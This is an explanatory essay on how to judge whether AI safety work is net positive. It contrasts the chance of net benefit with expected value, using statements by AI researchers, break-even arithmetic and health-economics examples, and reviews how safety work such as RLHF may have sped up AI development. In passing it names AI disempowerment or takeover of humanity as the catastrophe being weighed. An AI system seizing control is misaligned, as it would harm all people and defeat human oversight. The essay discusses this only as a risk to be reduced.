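# Probability of net benefit versus expected value when judging AI safety work

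## What it means to say that AI safety work is probably net positive

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy work meant to lower the chance that artificial intelligence does serious harm. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and some of it may speed up the development of those systems or win the companies undeserved trust. People in the field therefore disagree about whether a given job, project or organisation does more good than harm. They often state their view as a probability, saying that the work is "probably net positive" or that there is some percentage chance it is a mistake. This probability is a *chance of net benefit*. It differs from an *expected value*, which also takes into account how large the good or harm would be.

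Two statements from 2025, both about the AI company Anthropic, illustrate the difference. The first is by Drake Thomas, whose public profile places him on Anthropic's pretraining team as of October 2024. He was commenting on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) urges people to say openly what they believe about the dangers of AI. Thomas objected to another commenter's suggestion that employees of AI companies are evil. He said that he works on capabilities, helping to make the company's models more able, because he thinks this reduces existential risk on net. He also put "around a 25% chance" on this being "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world".

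In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was leaving a large philanthropic funder, where he had studied AI risk for almost seven years, to help design the written guidance on how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. His provisional view was that Anthropic is "net positive in expectation for the world", though he was less sure of this than he would like to be.

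Thomas stated a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, for one kind of outcome. The words "immensely harmful" suggest roughly how large that harm would be, but he didn't say how large the good he hopes for would be. His chance of net benefit is at most about 75%, and it could be a good deal lower, because that 75% may include outcomes in which his work does mild harm or makes no difference.

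Carlsmith stated an expected value, or at least its sign. "In expectation" means on average over the possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability. He gave no probability, and readers can't work one out from what he wrote. Someone who thought Anthropic more likely to do harm than good could still agree with him if the possible good were large enough. He mentions that, as with most action on AI, it is uncertain whether the results will be good or bad overall. He also finds the arguments for and against the company so tangled that he is unsure of his own assessment.

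### The terms

A *frontier AI company*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, trains models at or near the limit of what current AI can do. Its technical staff divide roughly into people who make the models more capable and people who try to ensure that the models behave as intended and are hard to misuse. Thomas is on the capabilities side, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model picks up most of its general knowledge and skill from a huge body of data. His job counts as safety work only indirectly, and presumably because of who employs him, since he thinks that capabilities work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world. If he is right, whether the same task helps or harms the world depends on which company it is done for.

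An *existential catastrophe* is an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of control to AI systems. Carlsmith puts a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying the entire future of the species. People arguing about whether AI safety work is net positive mostly judge it by whether it lowers or raises this risk. One job can change the risk only slightly, and nobody can observe the change. When someone like Thomas talks about the effect of his work, he usually means a small change in the probability of a disaster that may never happen.

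This is why the percentages in these discussions are credences and not frequencies. An insurer can count how many houses in a thousand burned down last year, but nobody can observe a hundred Anthropics and count how many, such as 25, turned out to be horrible mistakes. Thomas's figure sums up his judgement of the arguments and can be no more reliable than that judgement. People's judgements of their own work can also be self-serving. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research on deep learning helped to make current AI possible, admits that he long played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. Carlsmith expects some of the same pressure at Anthropic, from colleagues who share a view of the world and from a salary and shares in the company. None of this gives a rate at which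 to discount such a credence, but it does mean that the claim that some work is probably good is weaker evidence from the person who does the work than from someone with nothing to lose.

The last term is the *counterfactual comparison*. The *net effect* of an action is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. This differs from the total of what the actor takes part in. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it, but also that the company is net positive in expectation. These beliefs are compatible. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% with Anthropic and 21% without it. The company then lowers the risk by one percentage point, even if its own models cause the catastrophe in a substantial share of the cases where one occurs.

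### Project, job, organisation, field

"AI safety work is net positive" can refer to one project, one person's job, an organisation or the whole field, and it may be true of some of these but not others.

The probability that a safety project helps and the probability that it does harm can add up to less than 100%, because the project may have almost no effect. One argument against the project that Carlsmith joined is that the dangerous models will be the ones that disobey their written guidance, so the wording of the guidance hardly matters. If that is correct, the project's net effect on the risk is close to zero. Carlsmith gives the argument some weight, but he answers that even an obedient model could do catastrophic damage under badly chosen instructions, and that the content of the guidance may affect how hard it is to get a model to follow it.

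A job in AI safety can have downsides even if the work itself is excellent. Carlsmith worries that working for an AI company will limit what he can say in public, and that readers will take his move as a stronger endorsement of the company than he intends. He also concedes that he is adding to a concentration of safety-minded people at one company, which brings groupthink and makes the company harder to criticise.

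Judging an organisation means weighing still more effects. Carlsmith counts as benefits the things a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, such as running safety research on the most advanced models and sharing the results, showing the public what dangerous model behaviour looks like, and supporting the right regulation. He counts as harms the company's part in intensifying the race between developers, bringing powerful AI sooner and deploying it riskily. He judges that the benefits outweigh the harms, though he distrusts any story in which Anthropic does the right thing when doing so would cripple its business.

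The field is the hardest of the four to judge because its boundary is unclear. A group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic, saying that they wanted to put safety first. Prominent people in the safety community encouraged engineers to join, and wealthy allies invested. Someone who counts any harm Anthropic does against the field should, to be consistent, also credit the field with equally remote benefits. A funder considering one more grant needs to know what that grant would add, which can be positive even if the field's total effect since it began is negative, or the reverse.

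Carlsmith gives the clearest account of how a person's work can be net positive even if their organisation is not. He writes that whether Anthropic as a whole does good does not settle whether he should work there, so long as his own presence would do good. He knows several safety-focused people at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and it seems to him good in expectation and morally right for them to work there. He starts from the presumption that a person who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm, because a new employee normally adds force to the institution's effect on the world. The presumption does not hold if the person's own work pushes strongly enough in a good direction. Carlsmith wants people to check this case by case and to allow for their biases. He treats whether such a job is morally permissible as a separate question,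 since some moral rules forbid taking part in a harmful enterprise even where taking part would help.

How easily the presumption can be overturned depends on the job. A safety researcher who publishes methods that any developer can adopt may do good regardless of what happens to their employer. Someone who trains better models strengthens the whole company, so its faults count in judging their work. Thomas asks whether Anthropic's failures are large enough to make his contributions to the company net negative. He considers it extremely implausible that its leaders are deceiving staff about their aims. He thinks people should instead watch for well-meaning leaders with mistaken or biased beliefs, staff who care less about the mission and work without much oversight, and incompetence. His judgment of the job therefore depends heavily on his judgment of the company, while Carlsmith's depends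 on it less.

### Compared with what?

A net effect is the difference between two worlds, so its sign depends on which world is used for comparison. For a job, there are at least three possible comparisons: the post stays vacant, the company hires somebody else, or the person does other useful work. To see how much the choice matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher would do 10 units of good at a frontier company and the next-best candidate for the post would do 8. At an independent organisation, the researcher would do 5. If the company turned the next-best candidate down, that candidate would do 4 somewhere else.

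| What the comparison includes | Good done if the researcher takes the job | Good done if not | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post stays vacant | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| The company hires the next-best candidate | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| The same, and the researcher works elsewhere | 10 | 8 + 5 = 13 | −3 |
| The same, and the candidate would also have worked elsewhere | 10 + 4 = 14 | 13 | +1 |

The researcher does the same work in every row. Two people could agree on every fact about that work and still disagree about whether the job is net positive, because one is thinking of the second row and the other of the third. The last row is the most complete, but it also requires the most guesswork about strangers.

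The alternative to a job on a company's safety team is sometimes concrete. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) describes moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He holds that competition drives every frontier company to spend too little on safety. To judge his old job as a choice, one would have to compare it with what he can do at METR and with the work of whoever took his place. Bengio now asks safety-minded staff in general to make the same kind of move. One can accept Bengio's advice without believing that safety teams do harm, as long as one believes the same people would do more good outside.

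The comparison is no simpler for an organisation. Carlsmith pictures the current AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and feels worse about the version without it. But he cautions that this comparison must include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If many of them would be strengthening nonprofits, governments or other companies' safety teams, the world without Anthropic looks better than if one merely deletes the company from the present. A world where Anthropic had never existed also differs from one where it closes tomorrow, because closing could change only future effects and would not undo whatever the company has already done to speed up the race. A third comparison is with a world in which every developer stops. Carlsmith believes that a wiser and better coordinated world would let no company build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human,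 given how little anyone knows about doing it safely. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down by itself while the others carry on.

People often use "net positive" to compare doing the work with not doing it, and ask separately whether something better is available. One commenter who discussed Thomas's job with him guessed that the work was good for the world but probably not the best thing Thomas could do. Carlsmith, too, expects that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere. Separating the two questions is reasonable, but it means the probability of net benefit isn't enough to choose between jobs, since a job with a 90% chance of net benefit may still be worse than one with a 60% chance.

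Thomas accepted that people should care about more than whether AI safety work is net positive, but he argued that its effects are so large that being net positive is often enough to make it better than many alternatives. The commenter replied that it would not be enough to make it better than the best few options a person could find after several days of thought and conversation. If the effects are as large as Thomas thinks, the 25% chance of a horrible mistake is also a chance of very large harm. The percentage doesn't show whether the good in the remaining cases would make up for that harm, so a chance of net benefit is not enough on its own to guide a choice.

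## How the chance of net benefit and the expected value come apart

Let *V* be the net effect of a piece of work, in a unit such as percentage points of existential risk removed. *V* is positive if the work does good on balance and negative if it does harm. The chance of net benefit, *p*, is the probability that *V* is positive, and *q* is the probability that it is negative. The *average gain*, *G*, is the mean of *V* when it is positive. The *average loss*, *L*, is the mean absolute value of *V* when it is negative.

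Good outcomes add *p* × *G* to the expected value, and bad ones take away *q* × *L*. Outcomes with no effect add nothing, however likely they are. So:

Expected value = *pG* − *qL*

Suppose for the moment that the work is certain to have some effect, so that *q* = 1 − *p*. The expected value is then zero when *pG* = (1 − *p*)*L*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*G* + *L*) = *L*, and therefore:

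Break-even chance = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The work has a positive expected value if its chance of net benefit is above this break-even chance and a negative one if it is below. The break-even chance depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. Three invented projects show how much it can vary.

| Project | *p* | *G* | *L* | Break-even chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and loss of equal size | 55% | 1 | 1 | 50% | +0.10 |
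| Loss three times the gain | 55% | 1 | 3 | 75% | −0.80 |
| Gain five times the loss | 45% | 5 | 1 | about 17% | +1.70 |

Someone who approved every project that was more likely than not to do good would accept both 55% projects, including the one that loses 0.80 on average. They would reject the 45% project, which is easily the best of the three.

The same formula applies to Drake Thomas's estimate for his own job at Anthropic. On the reading most favourable to him, *p* is 75% and *q* is 25%, so his work has a positive expected value as long as the average harm is less than three times the average benefit. If a third of that 75% is a chance of making no difference, the limit falls to twice the average benefit. He expects the harm, if there is any, to be immense, so whether the expected value is positive depends on how large the benefit would be. In AI safety, that depends on such things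 as how much the work speeds up other developers.

Doctors call the break-even chance the treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Treatment gives a sick patient a net benefit, *B*, and causes a healthy one a net harm, *H*. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). If the benefit to the sick is nine times the harm to the healthy, the threshold is 10%, so the doctor should sometimes prescribe a drug to a patient who is probably healthy.

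Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. The classic formula requires the probability and the sizes to be independent, so it goes wrong if the same facts enter both. The same kind of error can occur when someone puts another person's credence into *pG* − *qL*. A researcher who is frightened by how bad a mistake would be may say "60% likely to be good" where a calmer colleague with the same beliefs would say 80%. Multiplying the remaining 40% by a very large *L* then counts the severity of the mistake twice, once in the probability and once in *L*.

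### Mean and median

The expected value is a mean. The *median* is a value with at least half of the probability at or above it and at least half at or below it. The project whose loss is three times its gain has a median effect of +1 and a mean of −0.80. The project whose gain is five times its loss has a median of −1 and a mean of +1.70.

If *p* is above one half, the median is positive, because more than half of the probability lies above zero. Conversely, if the median is positive, *p* is at least one half. So a person who says "my median estimate is that this work helps" is making the same claim about its direction as one who says "it will probably help". The median also gives a size, which makes it sound more informative than it is. If the possible loss in the second project were 300 instead of 3, the median would still be +1, but the mean would fall to about −134.

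The same caution applies to a "best guess". Judging the work by how it turns out in the most likely scenario leaves out every less likely scenario, including the ones with the largest effects.

### When the work may have no effect

Every project so far has been certain to have some effect. Much safety work may have none, so a claim like "it's 70% likely to be positive" is ambiguous. It can mean that the work has a 70% chance of having a good effect, or that *if* it has any effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good.

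A funder who hears only the chance of net benefit can't tell whether a project's expected value is positive or negative. Suppose two researchers both say "70%", and that *G* is 1 and *L* is 3 for both of their projects. The first means 70% conditional on the project having an effect, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it has none. That leaves a 14% chance of benefit and a 6% chance of harm, so the expected value is 0.14 − 0.18 = −0.04. The second means 70% unconditionally, and thinks there is a 25% chance of no effect and a 5% chance of harm, so the expected value is 0.70 − 0.15 = +0.55.

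The break-even formula still holds when the work might have no effect, provided it is applied to the conditional chance. The expected value is positive when *pG* is greater than *qL*, which is equivalent to *p*/(*p* + *q*) > *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *p*/(*p* + *q*) is the chance that the effect is good, given that there is one. For the researcher who meant 70% as this conditional chance, it is below the required 75%, so the expected value is negative. The 80% chance of no effect shrinks the expected value to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, without changing its sign. The smaller size still matters when the same people could be working on something more likely to have an effect.

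So a low unconditional chance of net benefit doesn't by itself count against a project. A project with a 14% chance of doing good and a 1% chance of doing equal harm is very unlikely to be net positive, but it is still well worth considering.

Another difficulty is that few projects have an effect of exactly zero. A paper that nobody uses still takes up some reviewers' time and perhaps teaches its author something. Take again the project with a 14% chance of real benefit and an 80% chance of nothing much. Its chance of net benefit is 94% if all the negligible effects are slightly good, but 14% if they are all slightly bad. Its expected value is almost the same in both cases because those effects are tiny. Anyone who quotes a chance of net benefit for such a project should say how small an effect they count as zero.

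### When the chance of net benefit is enough

In some cases, *p* determines whether the expected value is positive. For example, if gains and losses are equal in size on average, the expected value is (*p* − *q*) × *G*, which is positive whenever benefit is more likely than harm.

Symmetry about the mean, as in a bell curve, is also enough. The mean then equals the median, so a positive mean implies a chance of net benefit above one half. The average gain and average loss can still differ in size. For a bell curve centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of net benefit is 84%, the average gain is about 1.29 and the average loss is about 0.53.

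If the work cannot do harm, *q* is zero and any chance of benefit makes the expected value positive. People who treat wasted money as the worst outcome of safety research are assuming that *q* is zero.

All these conditions apply to a single choice between doing something and not doing it. Health economists found that they are not enough to pick the best of several options.

### The treatment most likely to be best

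A health service that chooses between treatments has to weigh health gained against money spent. Economists compare the two by calculating the *net monetary benefit*, which is the health gain multiplied by what the service is willing to pay for one unit of health, minus the cost. According to the paper on the modelling software *hesim* (2021), the service should prefer a new treatment to the old one if the new one's expected net benefit is higher.

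Economists run a model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs from probability distributions each time. They then calculate each treatment's average net benefit and the share of runs in which it has the highest net benefit, which they call its probability of being cost-effective. A *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve* plots this share against the service's willingness to pay. It is the most widely used way of presenting uncertainty in the field, according to *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*.

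The treatment with the best average result may not be the one that is most often best. *Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty* (Bilcke and Beutels, 2022) illustrates this with two new strategies and four runs of a model. The figures are net benefits in euros, compared with the existing strategy.

| Run | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
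| 1 | −38,400 | −38,500 |
| 2 | +1,950 | +1,900 |
| 3 | +2,300 | +36,200 |
| 4 | +28,200 | +1,700 |
| Average | −1,488 | +325 |

Strategies A and B each beat the existing one in three of the four runs, so each has a 75% chance of net benefit. Yet on average A is worse than the existing strategy and B is slightly better. A gains about €10,800 on average in the runs where it does better and loses €38,400 in the other, so it would need a 78% chance of net benefit to break even. B gains about €13,300 on average and loses €38,500, so it needs only 74%. A is the best of the three strategies in two runs and B in one, so a committee that chose the strategy most likely to be best would choose A, which has the worst average.

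Bilcke and Beutels find the same thing in a real analysis of typhoid vaccination in Nepal, using 2,000 runs of a model with 24 uncertain inputs. If Nepal is willing to pay $250 to avert the loss of one year of healthy life, the best policy on average is to vaccinate infants routinely and add a one-time campaign for children up to the age of five. That policy has a 7.25% chance of being the best, compared with 70.6% for not vaccinating at all. It still does better on average because it loses less when it is the wrong choice. It then falls short of the best policy by an average of $15.8 million, compared with more than $58 million for not vaccinating. Multiplying each shortfall by the probability that the choice is wrong gives an expected loss of about $15 million for the campaign policy and $17 million for not vaccinating.

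A middle option like this can have a low chance of being best even if every distribution is symmetric. Barton, Briggs and Fenwick (2008), in *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions*, assumed normal distributions and showed that the option with the highest expected net benefit may never be the one most likely to be best. Suppose, as an invented example, that two projects are opposite bets on one open question, so that whatever good one does, the other does the same amount of harm. Each project's effect is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious third project does 0.1 units of good whatever the answer. It has the highest expected value, but it is the best of the three only when the effects of the other two are within 0.1 of zero, which happens about 8% of the time. Each of the bets is best 46% of the time.

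The argument for deciding by the average goes back to *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999). The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* explains the article's reasoning. A health service has to choose a treatment and cannot put the decision off. If it rejects a treatment with the better average because the difference isn't statistically significant, it is choosing the treatment that looks worse, and patients or taxpayers bear the loss. *Representing uncertainty* (Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, 2001) proposed a cost-effectiveness frontier to go with the acceptability curve. The frontier marks the option with the highest expected net benefit at each level of willingness to pay, so that readers of the graph don't just pick the highest curve.

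Even so, the mistake has persisted. Bilcke and Beutels point to guidelines of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which define the cost-effective option as the one with the highest probability of being cost-effective. Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues (2007) argued in *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis* that the profession should rethink its use of the curves, because very different distributions can produce the same curve. With two treatments, for instance, making every loss ten times as large does not change the share of runs in which each treatment is better.

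### Forecasts and payoffs

Writers on finance and forecasting have made much the same point. Taleb and Tetlock's *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) separates "binaries", which are predictions or bets with a yes-or-no result, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff can take many values. Most of what people care about is vanilla, but they often answer the yes-or-no question because it is easier. An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* gives the example of a forecast that a company will be profitable, which would be correct whether the profit was one dollar or ten billion.

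In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably go up. The manager is furious to discover that the trader has bet on a fall, but the trader's forecast and his bet are consistent. To use invented numbers, if the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, the average change is a fall of 2.3%, so betting on a fall is sensible.

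Taleb notes that a probability is the expected payoff of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of net benefit is therefore the expected value of a bet on AI safety work that pays as much for a trivial improvement as for preventing human extinction. According to Taleb, this kind of bet differs most from the real stakes when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the average outcome.

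Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about what this means for forecasting. Tetlock is known for tournaments in which the best amateur forecasters, or "superforecasters", competed on geopolitical questions, and in 2022 Taleb and his co-authors called that research programme a masquerade. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments covered events that were between 10% and 90% likely and would be settled soon, and were never meant to measure extreme risks. They also argued that nobody can do without probabilities. A government cannot prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, so it must set priorities, and these depend on judgements of probability even if it doesn't admit to making them. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology.

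Tetlock and his colleagues are right on this point, because the formula includes both *p* and *q*. They propose that forecasters estimate the probability while policymakers decide how high it must be before they sound the alarm. The break-even chance is such a threshold. It depends only on the sizes of the benefit and the harm, and it is useless without some idea of how likely the benefit is. But Tetlock and his colleagues concede that they don't know how much their methods can improve judgements about rare, high-impact events, which matter most here.

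### What carries over to AI safety

The arithmetic is the same for a vaccine and a safety project, but the advice health economists draw from it depends on circumstances that AI safety researchers mostly don't share.

A health economist who knows a treatment's chance of being best also knows its average, because both come from the same model runs, and so loses nothing by using the average and ignoring the chance. Thomas's 25% did not come from a model, and to use expected value instead he would need estimates of *G* and *L*, which he may be unable to supply. His percentage is still somewhat useful because it gives a break-even ratio of three to one, and he can ask whether the harm could plausibly be that much larger than the benefit.

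The percentages also describe different things. In health economics, a 70% probability that a treatment is cost-effective is a 70% probability that it is better *on average* across many patients. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a statement such as "I'm 70% sure that this work is net positive in expectation", which is close to how Joe Carlsmith talks about Anthropic. That statement can be true even if the overall expected value is negative. If there is a 70% chance that the expected value is +1 and a 30% chance that it is −3, the overall expected value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

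Claxton's argument also assumes that the choice cannot wait. This is true of some decisions in AI safety, but a researcher can often put off a project, run a small version of it or ask for criticism first. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, an account of the influence of Claxton's and his colleagues' work, describes later research on when a health service should hold back a treatment that looks cost-effective. Waiting may be right if approval would hinder further studies or commit money that the service cannot recover. An AI safety researcher who fears speeding up a race between developers has a similar reason to wait, because nobody can undo the speed-up.

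Health policy and AI safety work differ most in how many decisions people make and what they can learn from them. The York account counts 161 pieces of guidance on health technologies that NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to use, had issued since 2008. Over that many decisions, good luck with one treatment tends to offset bad luck with another, so the total comes out near the sum of the averages. People can also use trials and patient records to find out that a model was wrong. A safety researcher picks a job only a few times in a career and never finds out how it affected the risk of catastrophe. Even in health policy, *BCEA* (2022) notes, being *risk-neutral*, which means ranking options by their average alone, is not always appropriate. A researcher who wants to go by expected value needs a reason that would hold for a single decision whose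 result nobody will see.

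## When the possible harm and the possible benefit differ in size

Some people who think AI safety work is worth doing give it only slightly better than even odds of doing good. Holden Karnofsky expects to keep overestimating how reliably good his actions are, and thinks the odds will move closer to 50% as he learns more. Schmied (2026) quotes him in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* and guesses, with little confidence, that there is a 60% chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far. At odds this close to even, the sign of the expected value depends mainly on whether the average gain, *G*, is larger than the average loss, *L*. Someone who accepts the 60% and rules out a zero effect should expect harm on average if *L* is more than 1.5 times *G*.

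Most safety work has both good and bad effects, and *V* is the good minus the bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new method speeds up AI development enough to cause 1 unit of harm whatever happens, and has a 40% chance of preventing 4 units of harm. Then *V* is +3 if the method works and −1 if it doesn't. The expected value is 1.2 − 0.6 = +0.6, although the method will probably do more harm than good. Technical research fits this pattern when its side effects are small and nearly certain and its benefit is large and uncertain. In other work, the possible harm can be larger than the possible benefit. For example, a law may bring a modest improvement if it goes well and a great-power conflict if it goes badly.

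### How safety work can do harm

A *capability side effect* is faster progress in AI abilities caused by work meant to make AI safer. It usually happens through investment. A method that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the sales attract investment that pays for more powerful models. Researchers and governments then have less time to prepare for those models. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise AI systems, thinks such side effects are basically inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures to do what people want.

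Marks was replying to *What just happened?* (2026), in which Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, argues that the line between safety research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Another reply came from a co-author of *Safetywashing*, which tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. Scores on about half of them correlated closely with general ability, so a researcher who improves a score on one of those benchmarks may only have built a more capable model.

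Safety work can also intensify competition. Ngo, drawing partly on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, recounts how Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to language models, which they thought had no grounding in the real world. Irving, a safety researcher, knew how far ahead OpenAI was and told his new colleagues that they had to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on DeepMind's first large language model. This kind of harm can be large because each company's progress pushes the others to spend more, so one person's decision affects developers they never worked for.

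Good intentions are weak protection against harm. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2022 that the company should build models close to the state of the art to study their safety problems, but should not race ahead of other developers. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Schmied describes it as having taken the lead.

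*False assurance* occurs when safety work makes a company or a model look safer than it is, which may lead governments to regulate less and users to trust it more. This can happen even when the work is excellent, since a respected safety team helps a company recruit for its other teams. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, but many more people will hear that he joined than will read the statement. Ngo objected that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, himself included, to behave with too little integrity.

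Safety work can also crowd out something better. One commenter on Schmied's list worried that attention to AI would leave other threats to humanity neglected. Raemon, a commenter on Ngo's essay, argued that companies will fix any fault that hurts their sales, so safety researchers who fix such faults early lose years they could have given to problems with no commercial reward. Raemon starts from the assumption that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless. Someone else answered that a company's wish to fix a fault doesn't mean people will wait until it is fixed. That seems right, so early work on commercial problems can still help.

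Crowding out counts as harm only if the comparison includes the displaced work, and the loss cannot exceed the value of that work. Harm from competition and false assurance is not limited in this way, so they are more likely to produce a very large *L*.

### Training from human feedback

The most disputed example of a capability side effect is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The method appealed to safety researchers because nobody knows how to write human values as a formula, but people can often recognise good behaviour. Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, saw it as a step towards supervising systems whose work people could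 not check unaided.

The first experiments taught simple behaviour to programs in toy environments. Later ones used language models, and in early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. At least one outside reader saw its commercial importance. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities, because it achieved equal performance with about a hundredth of the parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). ChatGPT, which used similar techniques, came out in November 2022 and set off a rush of investment.

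Two months later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on RLHF. He argued that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) rely on human judgement, so somebody had to find out how well that worked, and that the harm was small. He did not claim that all RLHF research was good, and he rejected the idea that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment.

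His first reason was that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it that way. He also argued that holding the method back would create an *overhang*, a stock of unused potential. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

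A commenter on Christiano's post was baffled by the claim about the bottom line so soon after ChatGPT's success. They guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of that to RLHF. Another commenter defended Christiano by arguing that the team that built ChatGPT, under John Schulman, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done this or something equally good anyway.

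If Schulman's team would have done the same thing, the early research caused little of the harm, but also little of whatever good RLHF has done. A commenter on Ngo's essay complained of "a kind of accounting fraud" in which people treat the benefits of their work as additional and the harms as inevitable. Applying the argument consistently reduces *G* and *L* together, so the break-even chance stays about the same.

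Ngo gave a longer history of the case in August 2026. Schulman's earlier project WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, had attracted researchers who cared about alignment and thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind and Anthropic, as at OpenAI, people who called themselves alignment researchers scaled up language models and then trained them with human feedback (RLHF). So when members of one group said that somebody else would do it anyway, that somebody was often another group of safety researchers. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had expected RLHF to fail and concluded afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

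Ngo disputes Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, citing OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. He thinks the larger model had learned from good example answers. If it was the unmodified GPT-3, the comparison shows only that some further training helps, which Christiano never denied. Ngo also conceded in the comments that the hundredfold figure might shrink considerably, since the small model had been trained to please the same raters. Hassabis's remark is better evidence that chatbots needed human feedback, because he was a sceptic who changed his mind when his own company's researchers made the method work.

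None of this shows whether the net effect was good or bad, and Ngo doesn't say that it does. He isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and he doesn't think he can judge that reliably. He concludes more firmly that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power, and neither should communities that let them. A commenter recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, one of the field's best-known pessimists, had liked one of the human-feedback papers. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky had mainly praised its measurements of how the method breaks down under pressure. The first comment still moved Ngo somewhat towards thinking that the research had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

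Marks accepted much of the history. He said that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change what he works on. But he wanted the benefits counted too. Today's models do much less damage than they could. Many reason in text that people can read, and they can help with tasks that have no automatic test of success, including safety research. He suspected that building AI out of language models, and the way people trained them, had a lot to do with this. Ngo replied that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly by luck.

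They agreed more about the overhang argument, which Marks now finds bad or half-baked. Its defenders accept that early acceleration brings dangerous AI sooner, but they care about how quickly AI then moves from the stage where it is dangerous enough to study to the stage where it could take over. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI reaches the first stage in 2028 instead of 2030. If the world's supply of chips grows at a fixed pace, there will be fewer chips in 2028 than in 2030, so the transition might take two years instead of one. That extra year is unusually valuable because researchers can work with the dangerous systems themselves.

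The argument fails if acceleration also speeds up the supply of chips, and ChatGPT's success did bring a huge amount of money into computing. Ngo notes that AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also says many safety researchers now expect AI to improve itself through better software alone, without being held back by a chip shortage. One commenter replied that having fewer chips would slow even this kind of self-improvement. The argument could therefore still hold in principle, but it no longer justifies treating acceleration as harmless. In the RLHF case, the capability side effect seems to have been real, but its size is uncertain, and the safety benefit is at least as hard to measure.

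### The founding of the AI companies

A larger charge is that people worried about AI helped to create the companies now building it. Before co-founding DeepMind, Shane Legg gave talks warning about the risks of human-level AI and was an early member of LessWrong, the online forum where much of the safety community took shape. *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, Ben's Bites' summary of a New York Times history, reports that many of the companies' backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it. Schmied says that safety activity contributed to the founding of all three companies, though to varying extents.

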